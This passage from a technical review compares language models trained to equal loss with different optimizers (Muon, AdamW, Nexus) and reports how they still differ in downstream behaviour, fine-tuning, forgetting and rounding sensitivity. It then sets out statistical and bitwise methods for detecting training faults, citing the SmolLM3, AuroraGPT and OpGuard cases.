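On a separate collection of held-out text, Muon matches the line's prediction even more closely. Between the two AdamW runs that define the line, the loss on this text fell by 0.59 nats for each nat that the pretraining loss fell. Given Muon's lower pretraining loss, the line predicts a reduction of 0.017 nats on this text, which equals the measured reduction. For Nexus, the line predicts a reduction of about 0.002 nats, but the measured reduction was 0.012.

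This result fits the nearly constant gap that Zhang and colleagues measured, token by token, between Adam and Muon models across different texts. It also extends the loss-to-loss laws to an optimizer that Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't test, though with only one model size and one main data set. The two kinds of model could still differ in their weights and in how much they forget during further training.

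The agreement is again looser for individual tests. Muon's model scored 5.3 points higher than AdamW's on BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles, and 3 points lower on HumanEval, a programming test. On MBPP, another programming test, Muon's model was 5 points more accurate even though its loss was 0.029 nats higher. Some of these differences are probably noise, because there was only one Muon run and the tests are small.

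### How to match models on loss

Models' pretraining losses can be compared fairly only if they are measured on the same validation text. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues raised the share of mathematics in the training data from 10 to 70 per cent. With AdamW, the pretraining loss fell from 1.606 to 1.033 nats, presumably because the validation text changed with the mixture and mathematics is easier to predict. The mean downstream loss fell by only 0.027 nats, and the loss on a fixed collection of other text rose from 1.302 to 1.399.

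The models should also be at the same stage of their learning-rate schedules. Muon ended below AdamW's final loss, so it must have passed that loss earlier in its run, when its learning rate was higher. Matching the two at 1.606 nats pairs a finished AdamW model with an unfinished Muon model, whose weights still contain more update noise. A cleaner test would use a shorter Muon run, with its own final decay, that ends at 1.606 nats. The same caution applies to the intermediate checkpoints that Mayilvahanan and colleagues used to fit their curves.

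Even then, two single runs won't match exactly. Running each procedure with several seeds shows how much of the remaining gap is due to chance, and several ordinary runs at slightly different losses show how much the loss-to-loss relation explains. Accuracy needs more care than loss. If two models each get about half of 100 questions right and their mistakes are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Testing both models on the same questions and counting those that only one gets right reduces this error, because most models fail on many of the same questions.

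How the experimenter chooses the settings also matters. Chen and colleagues rightly selected γ by its effect on pretraining loss. Choosing the γ with the best downstream scores and then reporting those scores would have biased the comparison in favour of Nexus.

### Where the evidence conflicts

Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied existing procedures, none of which was designed to change downstream performance at a given loss. Liu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues looked for procedures that do change it. Many sets of weights have the same loss, and a method designed to favour some of them can reach models that ordinary training rarely finds. The loss-to-loss laws describe the models that common procedures produce, so a new method that adds its own objective to the update needs its own downstream tests.

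At equal pretraining loss, the size of Nexus's effect depends on the measure. Nexus lowered the mean downstream loss by about 0.02 nats, which is small compared with the effect of changing the training data. Raising the share of mathematics in the data from 10 to 70 per cent lifted AdamW's GSM8K accuracy from 44 to 77 per cent, more than twice the largest gain from Nexus.

Models with nearly the same average downstream loss can still perform differently on individual tasks. The Muon and Nexus models had mean downstream losses within 0.005 nats of each other, but the Nexus model solved 59 per cent of the GSM8K problems and the Muon model 46 per cent. On BBH, the Muon model scored higher, with 41.9 per cent against 36.6 per cent for the Nexus model.

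## Differences that appear under unfamiliar inputs, further training or compression

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text like its training text, with its weights exactly as training left them. Both the text and the weights usually change once people start using the model, because users give it inputs that the training text didn't cover and developers fine-tune its weights or round them to save memory. The loss doesn't constrain what the model does with unfamiliar inputs or measure how quickly it gets worse as its weights change, so two models with equal loss can differ in both respects.

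### Unfamiliar inputs

In a well-known early demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added classifier. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on held-out pairs, and on average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of the pairs.

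The researchers then used sentences designed to expose models that answer yes whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only compares the words will answer yes. On pairs like this, where the subject and object are swapped, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. The shortcut usually gives the right answer on MNLI, so training does little to discourage it, much as nothing in the training of the classifier of squares and circles favoured shape over colour.

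*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding about the same 100 models. Grouping them by whether a loss barrier separated them gave almost the same two groups as grouping them by accuracy on the shortcut sentences. A barrier can therefore sometimes reveal a difference in behaviour, although there was no barrier between the shape and colour classifiers.

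McCoy and colleagues matched accuracy, not loss, and the spread they found came from varying the random seed. Some of the spread in any test score comes from the particular questions in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller version of BERT on another task. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but an estimated 0.21 if the supply of test questions were unlimited. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. The range McCoy and colleagues found, from 0 to 66 per cent, is far too wide to be explained by the choice of test questions.

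In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data of the same kind. They show that such models can behave very differently on other kinds of data, so a new seed may return a sound model or a faulty one. A flaw in the data is a different problem. In one case they cite, a skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the marks helped to predict the labels, any accurate model trained on those images would tend to use them, whatever its seed.

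D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, and found it in all four. Their models were much smaller than today's language models, whose broader training data should close some of the gaps, but probably not all.

### Equal error, different forecasts

Changing the optimizer can also change which function a network learns. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Error, Different Function* with networks that forecast the volatility of American shares (how much their prices move) from the previous 100 days of data. They combined four network designs with three optimizers (SGD, Adam and Muon), tuned each of the 12 combinations separately and trained each one 13 times.

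On 564,795 held-out observations, the combinations' average squared errors ranged from 57.5 to 59.1 per cent of the variance in the target. In 59 of the 66 pairwise comparisons, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, which does not show that the errors are equal. When the researchers tested for equality to within half a percentage point, 31 of the 66 comparisons passed.

They then measured the typical distance between two models' predictions, in standardised units:

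| Network | Two Adam runs | Two Muon runs | One Adam run, one Muon run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feed-forward | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0.054 |
| Convolutional | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.069 |
| Transformer | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.055 |

For the first three designs, switching optimizers changed the predictions 22 to 35 per cent more than rerunning the more variable optimizer did. For the transformer, it changed them 8 per cent more, which could be due to chance.

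In a further experiment, the optimizers started from the same weights and saw the same data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the predictions of models trained with different optimizers were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as those from repeated runs of either optimizer alone. The exception was again Adam against Muon in the transformer. Cortesi and colleagues consider this experiment decisive because, they argue, it removes randomness from the comparison. But some randomness remains, since a one-bit change can separate two runs with the same starting weights as much as a new seed does. The optimizers also had different learning rates and weight decay, which may account for part of the gap in predictions.

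The models' predictions in this experiment differed by 5 to 17 per cent of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7 per cent of it. This is possible because small deviations from the best possible forecast add little squared error. Suppose one forecast is u above the best possible one and another is u below it. They differ by 2u, but each has an extra squared error of only u². If 2u is 17 per cent of the typical error, u² is about 0.7 per cent of the typical squared error.

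The loss of a language model behaves similarly near its minimum. If a word is the correct next token half the time, a model that gives it a probability of 0.45 and one that gives it 0.55 both have a loss just 0.005 nats above the minimum, even though only the second model predicts that the word is more likely than not.

Small differences in forecasts can matter when people act on them. Cortesi and colleagues used two of the feed-forward networks to choose shares by predicted volatility. The resulting portfolios had almost the same return relative to risk, but one replaced 16.3 per cent of its holdings each day and the other 10.5 per cent, so the first would cost much more to run. The test included some of the networks' training data.

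The learning rate limits how sharply curved a region SGD can stay in, which may be part of the explanation. When Cortesi and colleagues continued training a feed-forward network with a tenth of the learning rate, the largest curvature rose from about 29 to 85, and the loss kept falling. Before the change, the run had been staying in a region that its step size allowed, rather than at a minimum of the loss.

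These results are weak evidence about large language models. The networks were small, and the target was so noisy that a simple linear formula had a lower error than all 12 combinations. The transformer, the design closest to a language model, also showed the smallest difference between Adam and Muon.

### Muon and the bias towards simple solutions

SGD tends to learn the strongest pattern in the data first and weaker ones later, which is known as simplicity bias. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, argue that Muon lacks this bias and that models trained with it can generalise worse as a result.

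To see why, take the network abx with a target output of sx, where a larger s means a stronger pattern. Let a and b start equal and small. With very small steps, gradient descent changes a at the rate

da/dt = a(s − a²)

so a at first grows exponentially, and faster for a larger s. The theory uses a simplified Muon without momentum, which sets every nonzero singular value of the update to 1. With one weight per layer, this means that

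da/dt = 1 until a² = s

Under suitable starting conditions, a wider linear network behaves like several of these small networks side by side, one for each pattern. The table shows the product ab over time for a strong pattern with s = 4 and a weak one with s = 1, both starting at 0.0001. Each optimizer has a different time scale, so only the order in which the patterns are learned can be compared across optimizers.

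| Time | Gradient descent, strong | Gradient descent, weak | Simplified Muon, strong | Simplified Muon, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.0007 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.98 | 0.005 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.69 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

Gradient descent almost finishes learning the strong pattern before it makes visible progress on the weak one. The simplified Muon learns both at the same speed and finishes the weak one first. Both optimizers end with the same function here because only one function fits the data. The order can matter when several functions fit. Once the network learns a simple solution that fits all the data, the gradient vanishes and the network learns nothing more complicated.

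#### Tests of the argument

Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with a linear network that had to recognise four symbols. The network had seven input sources, each encoding the symbols differently, and seven outputs, each with its own final layer. All of them shared one middle matrix. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output. Both SGD and the simplified Muon fitted the training data perfectly, so in this case the losses matched. Only the network trained with SGD also gave the right answers for the 35 combinations it had never seen.

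The likely reason is that all 14 combinations push the shared part of the middle matrix in the same direction, which gives that part a large gradient and lets SGD learn it first. Making the singular values equal removes this advantage. SGD's middle matrix ended with a rank of about 4, which is all the task needs, while the other matrix had a much higher effective rank.

In another test, a convolutional network learned to classify images of handwritten digits. Each image also had one bright pixel whose position identified the digit. The network trained with SGD relied more on the digit, and the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. When the pixel was much brighter, it became the stronger pattern, and the network trained with Muon did better on images that had only the digit. Learning all the patterns at once can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the strongest pattern is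 the one we want the network to use.

The test closest to a language model used a two-layer transformer that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the researchers then tested steps of −2. The model trained with SGD handled the new step nearly as well as steps of 2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly. But the SGD model also failed on the new step when the researchers replaced squared error with cross-entropy, added normalisation layers or added feed-forward layers, all of which are normal in large language models.

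SGD is also not a realistic alternative for large language models, because nobody yet knows how to train them stably with it. The practical choice is usually between Muon and AdamW, but AdamW failed the counting test too, as did Adam. In one simple linear network, a simplified Adam learns in exactly the same way as the simplified Muon. Switching from AdamW to Muon may therefore change the simplicity bias much less than the comparison with SGD suggests. Small-batch noise may also restore some of that bias, as *From Parallel to Sequential* argues.

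#### Memorising shuffled text

In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) found a difference between Muon and AdamW on real text. They divided 40 million tokens of web text into blocks and shuffled the tokens within about half of the blocks. A model can use grammar and meaning to predict the unshuffled blocks, but it can predict the shuffled ones only by memorising them. After training, they gave each model 128 tokens from a block and checked whether it reproduced the next eight exactly.

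| Optimizer | Training loss (nats) | Ordinary text reproduced (per cent) | Shuffled text reproduced (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.143 | 44.8 | 12.2 |
| AdamW | 1.440 | 49.8 | 7.0 |
| SGD | 2.310 | 60.3 | 1.3 |

The losses are far from equal, but Muon's model was not simply further along in training. It had the lowest loss yet reproduced less of the ordinary text than any other model, so much of its advantage in loss must have come from the shuffled half. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model trained with Muon starts memorising before it has fully learned the patterns. However, reproducing ordinary text exactly also takes some memorisation, so the test doesn't cleanly separate the two abilities. The difference may be smaller in single-pass pretraining.

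### Forgetting during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning teaches a model something new but usually makes it worse at predicting its pretraining text. Liu and colleagues found that a model forgets less if developers fine-tune it with the optimizer they used for pretraining. They pretrained two GPT-2 models with 123 million weights each, one with AdamW and one with Muon, and fine-tuned each on instructions, mathematics or code.

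A lower learning rate reduces forgetting but also slows learning, so a comparison at a single learning rate can mislead. The researchers tried several learning rates and compared forgetting among models that had learned the new task equally well. In all six combinations of model and task, the pretraining optimizer gave the best results.

The pretraining losses differed slightly, at 3.010 nats for AdamW and 2.974 for Muon. This doesn't undermine the main finding, because each comparison of fine-tuning optimizers starts from the same pretrained model. The paper doesn't report how much the results vary between seeds, but all six results agree, which would be fairly unlikely by chance.

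#### Weights and activations

The explanation starts from a difference in the stable rank of the two models' weight matrices. A matrix's stable rank is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is 100 for a matrix that stretches 100 directions equally, but about 2 if the matrix stretches one of those directions ten times as much as the others. Averaged over the layers, the stable rank was 65.75 in the AdamW model and 114.72 in the Muon model. The lower value for AdamW is consistent with the outlying singular values that Zhang, Kim and colleagues found in its matrices.

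The models' activations, the signals that pass through their layers, also differed. They were sparser with AdamW, meaning a few entries were large and most were close to zero. The difference was clearest in the inputs to each layer.

Sparse inputs limit the damage that an AdamW step can do. Adam changes every weight by roughly the same amount, R. In a layer that computes Wx, such a step changes each output by at most

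R(|x₁| + |x₂| + …)

Suppose x has 100 entries and a length of 1. The sum in brackets is 1 if only one entry is nonzero, but 10 if all the entries are equal, so Adam's largest possible effect on an output is ten times as great in the second case. Muon instead limits the singular values of its step, so it can change the output vector by at most R times the length of x, which is the same in both cases. An AdamW step therefore disturbs a model less when its activations are sparse, as they are after pretraining with AdamW.

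Liu and colleagues prove this, but only by assuming that steps come close to these upper limits and that each optimizer shapes the activations as described. The measurements only roughly support the second assumption.

#### Evidence from a larger model

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mathematics. Meta had pretrained this model with AdamW, and AdamW again gave a better trade-off than Muon. The researchers had no suitable Muon-pretrained model of that size, so the prediction that Muon forgets less when fine-tuning a Muon-pretrained model is supported only at 123 million weights.

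Liu and colleagues also tested LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves memory by freezing the original matrices and training a small low-rank addition to each. LoRA is usually reported to forget less than full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. But for every LoRA model in the GPT-2 experiments, at least one full fine-tuning run forgot less and learned at least as much. They could reproduce the usual result by keeping only the learning rate that was best for the new task. They cite *LoRA vs Full Fine-Tuning*, a 2024 paper by Shuttleworth and colleagues, as earlier evidence that LoRA doesn't always forget less.

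#### A lead that fine-tuning removes

Before any fine-tuning, the Muon model was ahead by only 0.036 nats on pretraining text, but by 0.25 on instructions, 0.26 on code and 0.31 on mathematics. This uneven lead fits poorly with the nearly constant gap that Zhang and colleagues measured on web text, and with the agreement between Muon and AdamW in Chen and colleagues' experiments, possibly because Chen and colleagues included mathematics in their training data, whereas these GPT-2 models had trained only on web text. The choice of optimizer may therefore affect loss more on unfamiliar kinds of text, though this is only tentative evidence because there was just one model per optimizer.

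Most of the lead on mathematics and code then disappeared. When Liu and colleagues used the same optimizer for both stages, Muon stayed well ahead on instructions but was only slightly better than AdamW on code and slightly worse on mathematics. They suggest that Muon's tendency to memorise hurts when a model must learn a new skill from little data. A developer who chose Muon for its lower pretraining loss could therefore lose the benefit on some tasks.

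### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning harder

A model with a lower pretraining loss can be worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from one pretraining run of OLMo-1B. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and about 2 per cent worse on a set of science questions. It was roughly as good as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

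Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged three fine-tuning runs, so the drop is unlikely to come from the fine-tuning seed. But all the checkpoints came from the same pretraining run, and the learning rate had fallen further in the later ones. To remove this difference, they pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. With enough pretraining, these models also got worse after fine-tuning at the higher learning rates.

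A simpler experiment on the small models suggests why. The researchers added random noise to the finished weights, in proportion to the spread of the starting weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. If the noise is small, the loss afterwards is about

L(T) + γ²S(T)

where T is the amount of pretraining, γ is the size of the noise, and S is half the sum of the loss's curvatures, each weighted by the variance of that weight's starting value. Longer pretraining lowers L but raises S. It stops helping once γ²S rises faster than L falls. The numbers in this example are invented:

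| Pretraining tokens | L (nats) | S | Loss after noise, γ = 0.1 | Loss after noise, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 3.50 | 1 | 3.51 | 3.54 |
| 40 billion | 3.40 | 2 | 3.42 | 3.48 |
| 160 billion | 3.35 | 4 | 3.39 | 3.51 |

With the smaller noise, more pretraining always helped. With the larger noise, the model performed best after 40 billion tokens of pretraining. Unlike random noise, fine-tuning moves the weights in chosen directions, but Springer and colleagues found the same pattern when they fixed the learning rate. Extra pretraining became harmful sooner at higher learning rates.

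This study did not compare models at equal loss, and the later checkpoints were better by design. It is relevant here because S can differ between models with the same L. For example, Chen and colleagues found much lower curvature with Nexus than with AdamW at nearly equal pretraining loss. A model with a lower S should tolerate larger changes to its weights, but neither study tested this at equal loss.

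It isn't clear how far the result extends to larger models. Springer and colleagues found no such drop in an OLMo model with 7 billion weights after up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model. If the drop depends on this ratio, the larger model would need around 20 trillion tokens to show it.

### Rounding the weights after training

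Developers often store a finished model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. Unlike rounding during training, this leaves later updates no chance to correct the errors. If the software rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of Δ, the error is spread evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 and has a variance of Δ²/12. Near a minimum, if the errors are small and independent, the loss rises by about

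(Δ²/24) × the sum of the curvatures

Removing one bit doubles the rounding step Δ, which roughly quadruples the increase in loss from rounding. This increase can differ between two models with equal loss because their curvatures differ. In the masked language model trained on books, for example, sharpness-aware minimization lowered the sum of the curvatures by about a third, so by this formula it would also make the increase about a third smaller.

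Curvature alone can be a poor guide to the effect of rounding weights, because real formats adapt the spacing between allowed values to the size of the weights. On a fixed grid, an error of 0.05 in b changes the output of the network abx by 0.05x when a = b = 1, but by 0.5x in the equivalent network with a = 10 and b = 0.1. If each layer has its own scale, the error in the second network shrinks with b to 0.005, and the output again changes by 0.05x. A single unusually large weight does more harm with these scales than on a fixed grid, because it makes the spacing coarser for every weight that shares its scale.

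The learning-rate schedule could also affect the damage from rounding. In Cortesi and colleagues' forecasting network, cutting the learning rate almost tripled the largest curvature while the loss fell. If the sum of the curvatures in a language model rises in the same way, the final decay that lowers a run's loss would also make the model more sensitive to rounding. Springer and colleagues' noise experiments suggest that longer pretraining increases this sensitivity too, but they are only a rough guide because their noise had a fixed size, whereas rounding errors grow with the largest weight in each block.

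## How to test whether a change altered the model

Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3's training after a trillion tokens because of a reused random seed. The model didn't fit on a single chip, so the software split its matrices between two, a method called tensor parallelism. Each chip drew the starting weights for its own half using the same seed, so the two halves started out correlated.

SmolLM3's loss kept falling and looked normal. Its benchmark scores rose too, but they were lower than those of SmolLM2, an earlier model with just over half as many weights, at the same point in training. SmolLM2's loss would have been a poor reference because the two models had different tokenizers and training text. Comparing SmolLM3's small-scale trials with one another could not reveal the fault either, because those trials had also split the model and presumably had the same fault.

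The engineers then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model twice with the SmolLM3 recipe, once split and once unsplit. The split version had a consistently higher loss and lower benchmark scores. The fault had affected the loss all along, but nobody could see this without a matching run that lacked it.

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller error, in a model for images and text that ByteDance trained on about a thousand chips. The error was in the routine that computes gradients for the embedding table, the matrix that turns each token into a list of numbers. With certain rare combinations of tokens, two operations could interfere and corrupt a few rows. Engineers searched for the cause for five days. A faulty run and a correct run on the same data had identical losses up to step 3,080. At step 3,081 the losses differed by 0.00001 nats, while the loss itself was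 above 4. It is unclear how visible the fault was in ordinary monitoring, because the paper mentions an alert on the size of the gradient in one place and lists the gradient as clean in another.

In *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (2026), Foreman, Nichols and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory describe moving AuroraGPT, a language model with 2 billion weights, to new training software. After the same number of tokens, the losses under the old and new software differed by about 0.02 nats, which they called run-to-run noise. They also compared scores on four benchmarks. But they don't report how much the loss normally varies between runs, and without that figure we can't tell whether 0.02 nats is a large difference.

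### What a few runs can rule out

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, trained language models of 60 million to 1.3 billion weights with several seeds each. The spread in loss across seeds was 0.006 nats after 1,000 steps for the smallest model, and 0.001 to 0.002 nats after 10,000 steps for all three sizes.

If the seed spread is s, the losses of two single runs differ by less than about 2.8s in 95 per cent of cases. A gap of 0.02 nats falls within that range only if s is at least 0.007 nats, which is larger than the spread in any of these fault-free runs. AuroraGPT may vary more because its design, optimizer and batch size were different. The judgement could therefore be right, but it needs better evidence because the gap might be equivalent to 16 per cent more computation.

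With n runs of each procedure, the 95 per cent interval for the gap is

(mean loss of B − mean loss of A) ± t × s × √(2/n)

The factor t widens the interval because s is estimated from so few runs. With three runs a side, t is 2.78, so a seed spread of 0.003 nats gives an interval of about ±0.007 nats. If the two means were equal, "we found no difference" would mean only that any real difference is probably smaller than 0.007 nats in either direction.

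An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The engineer first chooses the largest gap that would be acceptable, say 0.005 nats, and concludes that the procedures are equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside that margin. The usual version uses a 90 per cent interval because it combines two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level. This table assumes a seed spread of 0.003 nats:

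| Runs a side | 95 per cent interval (nats) | 90 per cent interval (nats) | Largest observed gap that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±0.0068 | ±0.0052 | None |
| 5 | ±0.0044 | ±0.0035 | 0.0015 |
| 10 | ±0.0028 | ±0.0023 | 0.0027 |
| 20 | ±0.0019 | ±0.0016 | 0.0034 |

With three runs of each procedure, no result can pass an equivalence test, not even a gap of exactly zero. Most teams can't afford ten full-sized runs, so they test for equivalence on small models and have to assume that the result holds for full-sized ones.

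### Comparing losses on the same batches

A paired comparison measures both models on the same batches and averages the differences, which removes the noise due to batch difficulty:

dᵢ = L(θ_B, batch i) − L(θ_A, batch i)

The standard error of the average over m batches is the standard deviation of the dᵢ divided by √m. Suppose, as before, that the loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across samples of 1,024 tokens, while the gap between the two models has a standard deviation of 0.03. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is 0.022 nats if the models are evaluated on different text and 0.001 if they are evaluated on the same text. Without pairing, the same precision would take more than 500 times as much text.

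Pairing precisely measures the gap between two particular models, but another seed could give a different gap. Using the same seed for both runs doesn't help much when training is long, because changing one bit can make two runs differ as much as changing the seed does.

Starting runs from the same checkpoint and training them on the same data helps more when the runs are short. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly trained a 135-million-weight model this way for about 800 steps. The final losses of any two fault-free runs were within 0.0005 nats of each other, although the gap reached 0.009 nats at some earlier steps. So a few short runs from a shared checkpoint can reveal an effect of 0.001 nats. They will miss effects that build up slowly, such as the rise in Apertus's loss 300 billion tokens after the switch to 8-bit arithmetic.

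### Testing the predictions

#### Loss by domain and by token

The paired difference can also be averaged separately for each kind of text:

ΔL_k = average of [L(θ_B, token) − L(θ_A, token)] over the tokens in group k

Comparing the models' losses on groups of tokens requires one pass through the held-out text for each model, and the software only has to save each token's loss before averaging. Even a small group can reveal a large change that the overall mean would hide. If the difference in loss between two models has a standard deviation of 1 nat across tokens, its mean over 1,000 independent tokens has a standard error of about 0.03 nats.

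With 100 groups and a 95 per cent threshold, about five will look different by chance, so any finding needs checking on fresh text. A larger weakness is that someone has to think of the groups. Measuring how much the loss gap varies across individual tokens avoids this problem. If it clearly varies more than it does between two seeds of the old procedure, the change has affected some tokens more than others, though this doesn't show which ones. Neither method measures how a model divides its probability among the wrong tokens.

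#### Disagreement beyond the seed baseline

Since two seeds already disagree on many inputs, the useful quantity is the disagreement that a change adds:

excess = D(A, B) − ½[D(A, A′) + D(B, B′)]

D(A, B) is the average disagreement rate between a run of the old procedure and a run of the new one. The other two terms compare runs of the same procedure with different seeds. For a single question, let aₖ and bₖ be the shares of old and new runs that would give answer k. The expected excess then simplifies to

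½ Σ (aₖ − bₖ)²

The excess disagreement between old and new runs is zero only if both procedures produce each answer at the same rate. Suppose 60 per cent of old runs answer yes to a question and 40 per cent of new runs do. An old run and a new run then disagree 52 per cent of the time. Two runs of the same procedure disagree 48 per cent of the time, so the excess is 4 percentage points. The raw rate of 52 per cent would look alarming on its own, but nearly all of it comes from seed variation.

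Testing whether an excess could be due to chance takes at least four training runs with the change and four without. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the most extreme division would come up by chance one time in ten. Eight runs can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, which lowers that chance to one in 35. Most of the compute goes to the extra training runs, because answering a few thousand questions takes little.

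Xia and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same top token. They injected faults into the training of a model with 1 billion weights, with and without protection. The unprotected model's final loss was 0.017 nats above that of the fault-free run, and it chose a different token 5.8 per cent of the time. The protected model's final loss was within 0.00004 nats of the fault-free run's, and it chose a different token 0.9 per cent of the time. That 0.9 per cent may be ordinary variation between runs, but confirming this would require comparing two fault-free runs.

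The test covers only the inputs someone chose. If it had used only ordinary sentence pairs, it would have missed the largest differences among McCoy and colleagues' BERT models.

### Looking inside the model

#### Representations

Two models can give the same answers and still carry different information in their internal signals, which matters if someone later fine-tunes them. A common measure of similarity is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X and Y hold the two models' activations at one layer, with a row for each input and the mean of each column subtracted. Then

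CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the activations differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale, and 0 if they are uncorrelated. The cost is one pass over a few thousand inputs.

CKA gives most of its weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose each model has two uncorrelated features, one with variance 100 and one with variance 1. If the models share the large feature but have unrelated small ones, CKA is still 0.9999. A small feature can matter a lot to a later layer, so a high score is weak evidence that two models are alike. As with disagreement, the comparison needs a baseline from pairs of models that differ only in seed.

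#### Weights

For weights, the corresponding measure is the relative distance after alignment,

‖θ_A − θ̃_B‖ / ‖θ_A‖

where θ̃_B is model B with its units reordered to match A's. Reordering is fairly cheap, while learned alignments require some training. Neither this distance nor a loss barrier between the aligned models reliably shows whether their functions differ.

Comparing weights is more useful within a single run, where it can show whether training is changing the weights at all. In an early run with AuroraGPT's new software, the loss looked reasonable, but the ARC-Easy score stayed near chance for more than 17,000 steps. The run stored its weights in BF16, whose values near 1 are about 0.008 apart. Typical updates to the scale factors in the normalisation layers were only 0.000016, so they were lost to rounding, and every scale factor was still exactly 1 at step 17,400.

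Foreman and colleagues then stored the weights in 32 bits. For a model with 20 billion weights, the ARC-Easy score had stayed at 27 per cent for 2,500 steps with BF16. With 32-bit weights, it rose to 44 per cent by step 800, though that run also used twice as many nodes.

The fault may have frozen many more weights than the scale factors. Weights in the other layers were around 0.02, where BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.000016 would usually round away there too. The proposed explanation, that those layers trained normally because their weights were much smaller, therefore seems doubtful. Counting the weights that are identical in two checkpoints would show how many were frozen, and it takes almost no computation.

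#### Gradient norms

The gradient norm is the length of the whole gradient:

‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + …)

Tracking the gradient norm takes almost no extra compute, because most training software already calculates it for gradient clipping, which shrinks the gradient whenever its norm exceeds a limit. A sudden jump in the norm can reveal a serious fault.

The gradient norm is insensitive to small errors, especially those perpendicular to the true gradient. Random errors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to it. Adding a perpendicular error 5 per cent as long as the gradient multiplies the norm by √(1 + 0.05²), an increase of about 0.12 per cent, which would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation between batches. The relative error that Ma and colleagues measured would be the full 5 per cent, but measuring it requires a healthy chip to compute the correct gradient as well.

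Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications during training. The norm stayed near 2 in most runs and reached values between 100 and 10¹⁹ only when the fault was in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. In every run with a flipped bit, the weights moved away from those of the fault-free run, though the loss usually stayed close to normal.

Engineers should also record the norm before clipping. Clipping multiplies the gradient by the limit divided by the norm, so an infinite norm gives a factor of zero. The whole batch then contributes nothing to the update, and the clipped norm looks small.

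### Recomputing a step and comparing bits

If two runs are supposed to do exactly the same arithmetic, every number should match to the last bit. A single mismatch shows that something differs, so there is no need to estimate how much results vary between seeds or to choose a threshold.

Saving every intermediate result would slow training about 3,000-fold, so Zhou and colleagues reduce each one to a short fingerprint. Their tool, OpGuard, combines the binary codes of all the numbers in a result using XOR, which gives a 1 in each position where an odd number of the codes have a 1. For example, 0101 and 0011 combine to 0110. Flipping any single bit in either code changes the fingerprint, though with plain XOR, two flips in the same position cancel out. OpGuard then finds the first operation whose fingerprints differ between the runs.

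The method requires a lot of preparation. Both runs need the same weights, batches and random numbers, and their software must add numbers in the same order. On a new model, engineers usually found 2 to 10 harmless mismatches first, such as in unused padding. The preparation helped OpGuard locate faults. It pinpointed all 20 production faults in its full form, but only 10 when Zhou and colleagues removed the controls on randomness and accepted differences of up to 0.00001 instead.

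OpGuard usually skips the most trusted basic operations, such as matrix multiplications, and checking the rest slows training by 25 to 45 per cent. Checking everything nearly doubles the training time, but a short test is often enough. Whenever Foreman and colleagues bring in outside code, they run 50 steps and accept the code only if the results match exactly. This test once caught an error in the reported loss. At the first step, the software displayed a loss of 1.07 nats for a model with a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens. An untrained model gives every token nearly equal probability, so its loss should have been near ln(256,128), or 12.45. The software had divided the loss by 12 before displaying it, but the gradients and updates were correct.

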